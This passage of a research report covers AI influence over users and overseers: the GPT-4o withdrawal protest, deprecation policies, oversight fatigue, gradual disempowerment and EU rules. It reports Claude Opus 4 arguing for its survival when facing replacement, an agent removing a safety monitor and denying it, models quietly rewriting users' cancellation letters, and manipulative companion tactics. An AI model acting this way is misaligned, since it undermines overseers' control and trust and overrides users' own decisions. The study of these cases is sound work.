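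The protesters objected to that figure because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. About 800,000 people make up 0.1% of all users, but if 40 million people had been able to choose the model, they would make up 2% of that group. OpenAI's percentage may be accurate but make the number of people who chose GPT-4o sound much smaller than it was.

Some protesters had motives other than loyalty to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, for example by mourning the model as a friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to appeal to users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but any difference in how often they expressed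 grief was within the margin of error. Someone who complains of losing an option they paid for is defending their own interests as a customer.

Wu's larger collection runs to March 2026 and contains 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted them, and 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal substitute, and a post could cite two reasons. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so a fairly small and committed group produced much of the protest on X.

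### The protesters' case

Three days before the withdrawal, the #keep4o community (2026) issued a press release demanding restored access, a public apology and the release of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training). The community described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, especially for neurodivergent people. In the movement's own survey of 604 users, 75% said the model had increased their real-world connections with people. Among those who used it for accessibility, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively.

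People whom GPT-4o had helped had the most reason to answer such a survey, so it cannot represent users in general. The argument doesn't depend on a representative sample, because losing a tool that makes a disability easier to live with is a real harm even if few people suffer it. The movement also accused OpenAI of breaking its word, since Altman had promised plenty of notice and users got 15 days. That complaint would stand even if every attachment to the model were unhealthy.

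Other parts of the press release are weaker. It cites Lai's study as evidence that people who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the resistance, but the study can't show who joins because every post in it already carried the protest's hashtag. It also reports that rights-based protest rose to 51.6% under coercion, a figure based on only 31 posts.

The demand for GPT-4o's weights matters most for control. OpenAI restored access to the model in August and withdrew it again in February, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Some users were already looking for ways around the withdrawal, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on attempts to recreate the model.

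### A test of lost empathy

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They ran 14 emotionally difficult scenarios five times on each model, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
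| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.115). The newer models were better at detecting that someone was in danger and slightly worse at withholding advice they should have left to a professional.

This doesn't prove that users imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman used a scoring tool made by the first author's company and did not check it against human experts. The scripted users could not react to what the model wrote and had no shared history with it. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, and most subscribers would have moved to a different one. Real users may have felt the loss of a tone or a familiar way of working that an empathy score doesn't measure.

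Keeman and Keeman suggest that people became devoted to GPT-4o because its empathy varied more and they remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and people showed no such devotion to it. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to fewer people having chatted with o4-mini. Their explanation remains a guess because the study had no human participants.

### Delay without a loss of control

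OpenAI still controlled GPT-4o. It rerouted conversations, set the date for the second withdrawal and carried it out, even though posting on X was heavier in February than in August. The outcome probably differed from August's for commercial reasons. By February, OpenAI had successors designed to meet the complaints, and few of its customers still used the old model.

The delay may have made users less safe. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, yet within days it was offering GPT-4o again. If Keeman and Keeman's crisis scores are right, subscribers also kept access for six more months to a model that more often missed signs of danger. The delay was not necessarily a mistake, since a company can reasonably accept some risk to give people time to adjust. But users' attachment clearly affected a decision about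 a model whose effect on users was in question.

There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought the protest, and the protest did not require it to. People liked its manner, some grew attached to it, and they defended it when OpenAI took it away. Partly in response, OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, so the protest may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors than on GPT-4o. If each generation of users resists losing a warm model and developers respond by making the next one warmer, models could become steadily harder to withdraw, even if none of them has that aim. But OpenAI may also have simply given customers what they asked for, as companies often do.

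A system's influence can also make it easier to withdraw. According to the press release, OpenAI updated GPT-4o's instructions after the January announcement so that it would present the move to a newer model as positive. If that is true, the company used the model's influence over its users to reduce their resistance, and a user who asked GPT-4o for an honest opinion had no way of knowing about the instructions.

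The case provides little evidence about emergencies. Anthropic's shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026 went ahead regardless of how much customers relied on them. A harder test would be whether a developer would withdraw a popular model when the evidence of harm is ambiguous. Withdrawal would certainly cost the developer money and might prove unnecessary.

### Commitments on retiring models

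A developer can lower the stakes of retiring a model by making retirement less final. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

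Two reasons for these commitments were that some users value particular models and that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the test left no other option. This is closer to what Soares and colleagues feared than anything in the GPT-4o case. Still, a model in a fictional scenario may be acting out a role, and the testers had designed the scenario to leave it few choices.

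Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its "musings and reflections". Anthropic gave it a newsletter, and staff review each essay before posting it.

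Keeping a model's weights probably strengthens human control. A company that can bring a model back is freer to withdraw it on suspicion, and users have less reason to panic. Acting on a model's stated wishes has a more mixed effect, because it lets the model's output influence decisions about its future. That influence is small, since Anthropic decides which wishes to grant and can veto an essay.

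Opus 3 also stayed available longer because it was popular, as GPT-4o had. Anthropic says that the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it has not promised to treat other models the same way. If only a few models can stay available, the ones people love most have an advantage, even though users' affection is a poor measure of a model's safety.

### Overseers who approve too much

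People can let harmful actions through even when nobody has tried to change their minds. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. An agent's request for permission encourages both errors because it starts by showing the overseer a proposed answer.

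Volume makes this worse, because an agent can produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them. It may also ask for permission so often that its user stops paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

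Workload can raise *q* even without manipulation. Suppose an overseer needs one minute to check a request properly and works eight hours, so she can check 480 requests. She approves any that she has no time to read.

| Requests per day | Checked | Approved unread | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| 960 | 480 | 480 | 0.5 |
| 4,800 | 480 | 4,320 | 0.9 |

If the overseer catches every bad request she reads, doubling her workload from 480 to 960 requests is enough to make her oversight worthless in the +10 or −20 example. A real overseer would read the risky-looking requests first, which would help as long as the dangerous requests were among them.

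Operators' skills also fade, because they get less practice as a machine does more, and this leaves them less ready when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer's approvals can become training data. A careless approval might train the next version of the agent to treat a harmful action as acceptable.

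Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots to write and study. Agents are too new for anyone to have studied people who have supervised them for years. Some of the extra trust may also be deserved. If an agent makes fewer mistakes each year, it is sensible to check fewer of its requests, as long as its remaining mistakes are no more harmful than before.

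Overload could make human overseers easier to persuade. A request for approval is a short written argument, and experiments show that AI systems already out-persuade expert humans in text chat. Those experiments measured opinions on public policy, though, and a trained overseer who expects mistakes and is accountable for them may be harder to sway. That resistance may weaken when the overseer is tired and still has 300 requests to read.

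Most discussion of this problem concerns the person operating the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that a judge or recruiter can keep formal authority while a system directs their attention and shapes their confidence, and that the people they decide about have even less say. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems and invented a publishing contract and a meeting to sign it. Nobody was overseeing the chatbot on his behalf. When the meeting didn't happen, he printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

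### Gradual disempowerment

Control could also weaken across a whole society without any single failure to shut a system down. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment and argue that people could lose influence even if AI improved only in small steps and no system sought power.

They argue that institutions serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and because states and companies need their work, taxes and spending. As machines outcompete people in work, decision-making, art and even companionship, institutions need people less and have less reason to heed them. People's loss of influence in one area then spreads to others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. People might still vote and be able to switch systems off, but find that using that power would mean giving up too much.

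The forest example shows how this could happen to people who never chose it. Suppose that residents have chatbots write their comments on the development, and the council receives 3,000 comments instead of the usual 50. A councillor is free to read every comment herself, but she will fall behind colleagues who use an AI summary. After a few years, nobody on the council may know how to judge a plan without AI summaries, and whoever shapes those summaries will have real power over what happens to the forest.

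*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. It also discusses a related account by Kasirzadeh (2025), in which AI slowly erodes economic and political systems, making collapse more likely. Kulveit's main worry is different, because institutions could keep running smoothly while taking people less and less into account.

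Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that existing institutions can absorb these pressures. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their argument that people can and should stay in control of AI, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. According to Aalborg University, they expect its effects to unfold over decades.

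The pace is slow because there are many steps between a discovery and its effects. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the later changes in how people live and work. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. A hospital or court that adopts such a product has to fit it into its rules, training and legal duties, which gives people many chances to notice a problem and refuse to use the product.

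This argument is stronger for hospitals than for companionship or personal advice. People can confide in a chatbot without a committee's approval, and many already do. Slow adoption by institutions wouldn't protect them from influence that reaches them directly. On the other hand, OpenAI did handle the pressure over GPT-4o by ordinary means. It gave users more time, changed the product and then finished withdrawing the model.

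### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual change, as do their critics, so slow change is not evidence for either side. They disagree about whether people's ability to correct AI systems will keep up with their reliance on those systems, and researchers could measure whether it does.

| Measurement | Result that would support gradual disempowerment | Result that would support the normal-technology view |
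|---|---|---|
| Time from finding a serious fault to withdrawing the system | Grows as more people rely on the system | Stays short even for popular systems |
| Share of planted errors that overseers catch | Falls over months or years of use | Holds steady or recovers with practice |
| Work an organisation can do with its AI systems off | Shrinks each year, even for essential services | Remains enough for essential services |
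| Decisions that people take back after a system fails | Few, because going back costs too much | Many, at least until someone fixes the fault |

The few existing cases give mixed evidence on whether users' reliance on a system slows its correction. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days but took six months to retire GPT-4o. Reliance may explain the difference, but the update was an obvious fault and the retirement was mostly a business decision. A fair comparison would need many systems withdrawn for similar reasons but with different numbers of devoted users.

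The effect of influence on overseers would be easier to isolate. Researchers could plant harmful actions among an agent's requests and randomly assign overseers to see either the agent's argument for each action or a plain description of what the action would do. The share of harmful actions that each group allowed would directly estimate *q*. If overseers who read the agent's argument allowed a larger share, the agent's influence would be weakening control. If both groups allowed the same share, the overseers' workload or lack of skill would more likely explain the harmful actions they allowed.

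## What can developers and users do, and how well does it work?

Developers can train models to manipulate less and to discourage emotional reliance. After one update in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT gave about 80% fewer poor replies to users who seemed too attached to it. But most such results come from the developers and measure what a model writes rather than how its users are doing. Users can start a fresh conversation, switch off memory, take breaks, ask someone else or leave. These steps are simple, but there is little evidence on how well they work.

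### Three developers' rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, are both used in training. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet trained models on it and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

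On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model should not give one merely because it thinks they would like it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of the examples. In one, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. In the other, ChatGPT should not push a paid subscription on someone who is short of money and needs only coding tips and help with emails.

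In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it would not allow people to use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these bans have not changed. In October 2025 OpenAI also added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, which neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override. OpenAI promises that in its own products personalisation will never override its firmer rules, but it only encourages other businesses to do the same. Someone using another company's companion app therefore has a weaker guarantee than someone using ChatGPT, even if both run on the same model.

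Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons to Claude, and keeps fixed rules for some high-stakes cases. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Claude may also give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action.

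Microsoft's draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. This would help a user whose agent won't stop, but would do less for a user who has grown too attached to an AI companion to want to stop it.

Written rules give outsiders a standard to test models against, but they don't guarantee good behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little guidance on difficult cases.

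### Manipulation in safety frameworks

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. As quoted by Winsome Marketing, it covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Counting a model's attempts at manipulation cannot show whether it has reached this threshold, because attempts often fail. To find out, DeepMind needs experiments on people, like those of Akbulut and colleagues.

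The threshold concerns misuse, large effects and high stakes. A companion app that made millions of people slightly more dependent could fall below it, particularly if nobody intended to misuse the model.

OpenAI had been rating models' persuasiveness before release, but in April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the categories its safety framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of use, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by looking for misuse after release.

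There is a reasonable case for addressing AI persuasion by monitoring for misuse instead of relying on laboratory tests. The harm depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people they reach, which a laboratory test can't predict. A company can also cut off a propagandist's account, whereas it cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen. But monitoring for misuse will not reveal a model that flatters everyone without being asked to. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in place when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

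Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI now counts emotional reliance as a safety risk, which brings part of the subject back into the company's safety work under another name. Testing for reliance might catch a model that encourages exclusive attachment, but it would not measure how well a model changes political opinions.

### Tests with simulated users

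Developers can look for manipulation cheaply before release by having another model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way, using 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, unclear rules, public controversies, shopping and life choices. In one, a person close to retirement who cannot afford to lose any money has to choose between safe savings and products that might pay more. A hidden instruction gives the assistant its main objective. The two models then talk for four turns, and the assistant writes reasoning that the simulated user never sees.

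A third model reads everything, including the private reasoning, and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency, invented authority and emotional blackmail. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150. All four rank highly for general ability, but GPT-5.4 does too and it scored lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

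Some less common strategies had a larger effect than the most common ones. Yue and colleagues rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, from 0 to 1. Each extra point of flattering feedback was associated with a drop of about 0.03 in this rating, compared with about 0.13 for invented authority. Flattery was far more common, so a developer that worked only on the most frequent strategies could miss the most damaging ones.

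The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to steer the user or prolong the conversation raised those scores by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

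However, the total score is hard to interpret, because a careful model could score worse than it deserves. The instruction to respect autonomy raised DeepSeek's scores for obfuscation and sandbagging (deliberately holding back). Yue and colleagues suggest that this may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. Simulated users also kept more of their independence in conversations with more sandbagging, which is odd if sandbagging is a form of manipulation.

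Simulated users let researchers put every model through the same conversations thousands of times without harming anyone. These tests can show that a model attempts manipulation, but they are much weaker evidence that it would succeed with people. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so the strong negative correlation between manipulation and user independence (−0.89) may partly reflect how GPT-4o portrays and judges manipulated people.

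Four turns are also too few for attachment to develop. Moore and colleagues found that models discouraged self-harm less reliably after hundreds of messages. Test results also depend on which users are simulated. Williams and colleagues trained a model that exploited only the most susceptible 2% of users, and it would have passed a test that didn't include them.

### Measured results

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The company had trained GPT-5 to discourage exclusive attachment, and Search Engine Journal reports that clinicians helped define which attachment is unhealthy. OpenAI then measured how often replies failed to meet its own standard.

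| Who judged the replies | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using recent ChatGPT traffic | After the update and before it | About 80% fewer replies fell short |
| Clinicians recruited by OpenAI | The updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o, in difficult conversations | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| OpenAI's automated test | The updated GPT-5 and the previous GPT-5, in difficult conversations | 97% of replies met the standard, up from 50% |

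The automated test shows the largest improvement. Failures fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction and more than twice the improvement the clinicians found. The comparisons used different older models, so the results don't contradict each other. But a company can train a model until it does well on the company's own automated test, and training one to satisfy clinicians is harder. However, the clinicians agreed with each other in only about three-quarters of cases.

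These figures don't measure whether users became less attached. A reply that suggests phoning a friend would count as a success even if the user ignored it and came back every night. To find out whether the update helped people, OpenAI would need to follow users over time and compare those who got the new model with similar people who did not.

By its own measurements, Anthropic halved sycophancy in relationship advice. Moore, Mock and colleagues' *DelusionEval* provides the best outside check, though it involved a later model and a problem other than sycophancy. It found that, on the same passages, GPT-5.4 showed behaviour linked to delusions 69% less often than GPT-4o. Developers seem able to improve what their models write, but it is less clear how much users benefit.

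### Changing direction in a long conversation

An assistant can also fail its users by holding them to what they wanted before. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses the term relational schema lock-in for cases where an assistant, without the user's permission, lets the picture of the user it has built from earlier exchanges override what the user now asks for. Sycophancy, by contrast, gives too much weight to what a person wants at the moment.

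Yang tested six models in conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In most conversations, the executive spent ten rounds defending the decision, sometimes with doubts, and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the rest, the executive came to regret the decision and then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. GPT-5.5 wrote what the executive asked for in all 45 of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When the requests came without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could still test wrote all 130 documents.

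A request to explain a sudden reversal may be good advice, especially as the executive gave no reason for it. But the models could have written the email and added their concerns. When the executive later asked for their opinion, the models gave one based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases.

Some models changed the decision without refusing. In a second scenario, a founder talked through plans to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 replies, 9 included that email, 36 included one that only paused or delayed the listing, and 45 included none.

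To see how this affects people, Yang recruited 360 American adults to make an imaginary $10,000 investment. Each participant worked with an assistant to write a letter to attract other investors. The main investor then pulled out most of their own money, and every participant chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and Yang varied the script at random.

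| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation letter | Sent a letter suspending the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 61% | 0% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work | 60% | 0% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55% | 0% |
| Questioned it using the participant's own earlier reason | 47% | 0% |
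| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 12% | 75% |

Open resistance from the assistant stopped many people from sending a letter, but everyone who did send one sent the letter they had asked for. When the assistant changed the letter without telling them, the number sent stayed almost the same, but most of the letters did something other than what the participants had asked for. Participants who got the altered letter could see its full text on their screens, yet they were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those who got the right one. Of the 45 who sent the altered letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

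Participants might read more carefully if their own money were at stake. They could not edit the letter themselves, only ask for changes, and the altered decision stayed in place when they asked for a change in tone. The experiment shows how easily people can miss such a change, but it does not measure how often real assistants make them.

### Users' options

Starting a new conversation is the simplest answer to lock-in. Every model in Yang's comparison cooperated fully when it had no history. In one of the public reports Yang collected, an assistant refused to help a logged-in engineering student choose electrical parts, then gave detailed help with the same request in a signed-out session.

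Switching off memory should have a similar effect across conversations, although Yang tested only history within one conversation. Yang also cites research in which memory profiles increased sycophancy. Switching off memory is less likely to prevent attachment, because a model's access to earlier chats made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. It also means the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation. OpenAI seeks a compromise in its new rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). For example, when comparing job offers, the model may use someone's earlier wish for predictable hours, provided it says so and lets them correct it.

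OpenAI has built break reminders into long ChatGPT sessions, but they are easy to dismiss, and many of the people in Shen and colleagues' Reddit study had already tried and failed to cut back. A break of a few days is still worth trying because it would give users a better idea of whether they depend on the chatbot.

A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone who does not share the first adviser's bias. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, chatbots sided with people who had behaved badly 51% of the time. If two chatbots made such mistakes independently, both would wrongly side with the user about 26% of the time:

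0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26

But chatbots trained in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. If a second chatbot always agreed with the first, the figure would stay at 51% and the user would feel more certain. A friend who knows the other person in the quarrel is a better check. Failing that, the user could describe the dispute from the other person's side in a new chat and see whether the verdict changes.

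Users can also ask for objections or both sides of a question in their own standing instructions. The instruction that made DeepSeek-V3.2 less manipulative was of this kind, but it was tested with a simulated user and worked on only one of the two models.

Leaving is the surest way for users to end a system's influence over them, but some AI companions make it difficult. One person in Yang's collection put off deleting their companions after the characters cried and begged. De Freitas and colleagues studied tactics that companions used when users said goodbye, so someone who finds it hard to leave may do better to close the app without saying goodbye.

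### Present wishes and longer-term interests

Developers have to decide what a model should do when someone asks for something they may later regret. One argument for complying is that people have a right to run their own lives. OpenAI says it wants models to follow people's instructions because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that training them to obey only when OpenAI approved of the result would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model can also be wrong about what is good for someone. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) quoted a user who said the old version had helped them through some of the darkest periods of their life. A company that withdraws such a model for its users' own good may be wrong about what is good for many of them.

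The case for protecting users is that what they want in the moment can result from flattery, pressure or exhaustion. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending messages that Claude had written at their request. Other users may have asked for protection in advance. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and told an assistant at the start of a project never to supply complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

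OpenAI tries to satisfy both sides in its revised Spec. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" lets people down, but one that secretly decides what they really want undermines their agency. So the model may point out consequences and help someone reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose as a decision they have made. Clubic gives the example of a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they then ask for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check once and place the order if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask for confirmation.

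Asking one question is a light safeguard. It suits someone who has changed their mind, but may do little for someone with a compulsion, who will say yes. The programmer's assistant followed the earlier instruction more strictly, which worked because the programmer still wanted it to. A user could choose between the two approaches in advance, for example by asking for a day's delay before any exception.

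Even a polite check has a drawback. In Yang's experiment, the share of participants who sent a cancellation letter fell from 88% to 61% when the assistant only asked whether they wanted to hear its view. But immediate obedience also served some participants badly. Of the 60 people whose assistant simply wrote the letter, 26 said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment. Only seven of the 60 had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a letter they no longer agreed with.

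Of the participants who chose to hear the assistant's view, 68% ended up preferring suspension, compared with 42% of those who declined. The view itself may have caused some of this difference, so their final preference is a poor guide to whether the advice was good for them or whether the assistant should have intervened. Asking participants again a few weeks later, without the assistant, would give a better idea of which response had served them.

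## What do laws require, and what have they achieved?

Most laws on AI influence require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. In the best test of that idea so far, labeling a chatbot as AI did not detectably change how persuasive it was, but a notice that also revealed the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its persuasiveness. The European Union also bans some manipulation, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In the United States, investigations and lawsuits have produced serious allegations against chatbot companies but few findings.

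### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which restricts the use of subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Authorities can fine a company that violates Article 5 up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

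Point (a) of the ban makes a practice illegal only if it meets all four conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each one, though only courts can give a binding interpretation. The last column of the table applies the conditions to the companion that, in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, hinted it had one more thing to say when a user tried to leave.

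| Condition | Meaning | The hint at goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Covers both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems | Met by any companion app on the EU market |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Includes exploiting a cognitive bias or a psychological weakness | Probably met, since the hint exploits curiosity |
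| The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect | The person becomes much less able to make an informed decision, and so makes one they otherwise would not have | Doubtful for a minute and a half of extra chat |
| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Physical, psychological, financial or economic harm to the user or someone else | Not met by one long goodbye, but perhaps by a nightly habit that ruins someone's sleep |

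A company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone. The Commission accepts that a model can learn to manipulate people during training, citing Carroll and colleagues among others. It exempts incidental manipulation as long as the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. A developer that released a sycophantic model without testing for sycophancy might struggle to claim that exemption.

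The ban also covers pressure that people notice but cannot resist, so a guilt trip can count. Lawful persuasion is exempt, which the Commission describes as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. A campaign chatbot instructed to hide its purpose does not fit that description, but it is still legal unless significant harm is likely.

This last condition narrows the ban most. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Yet the Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be significant, so many small effects do not add up to a violation. A chatbot that moved ten million voters by one point each would probably escape the ban. A therapy chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, one of the Commission's examples, would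 probably escape it too. Akbulut and colleagues would call such hidden influence a process harm, but damage to someone's deliberation is not enough by itself to violate Article 5.

The Commission includes companion apps in its examples of both illegal and legal systems. An app may be illegal if it makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like use that could lead to suicidal behaviour. An app that keeps people engaged by acting in a human-like way is legal if serious harm and unhealthy attachment are unlikely. A regulator would need evidence about how users fare over months to distinguish the two, and companies seldom collect it.

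Point (b) protects people whom a system exploits because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires significant harm, but it does not require proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may violate point (a). *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) proposed making both points more protective.

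### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI by the time the interaction starts. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. European Commission (2026) said that its enforcement powers and those of national authorities would begin on the same date.

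The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". Companion apps, financial or health advice and conversations with children will probably need repeated reminders. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. No notice is necessary where this is obvious, as with a coding assistant available only to professional developers. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, but the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in every EU language, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

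The guidelines on agents could matter more than those on chatbots. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. In Europe, Luna would have had to tell job applicants that they were talking to an AI. In the bakery example, the worker asked to tape up the "Closed" sign would learn that a rival café had ordered it, and would have a good reason to refuse.

### A test of the AI label

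In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a disclosure changes how persuasive a chatbot is (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). In their preregistered experiment, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They gave the model the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which told it to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

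The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw no label. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI, and then saw a banner repeating this throughout the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide this aim. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about what each person had seen.

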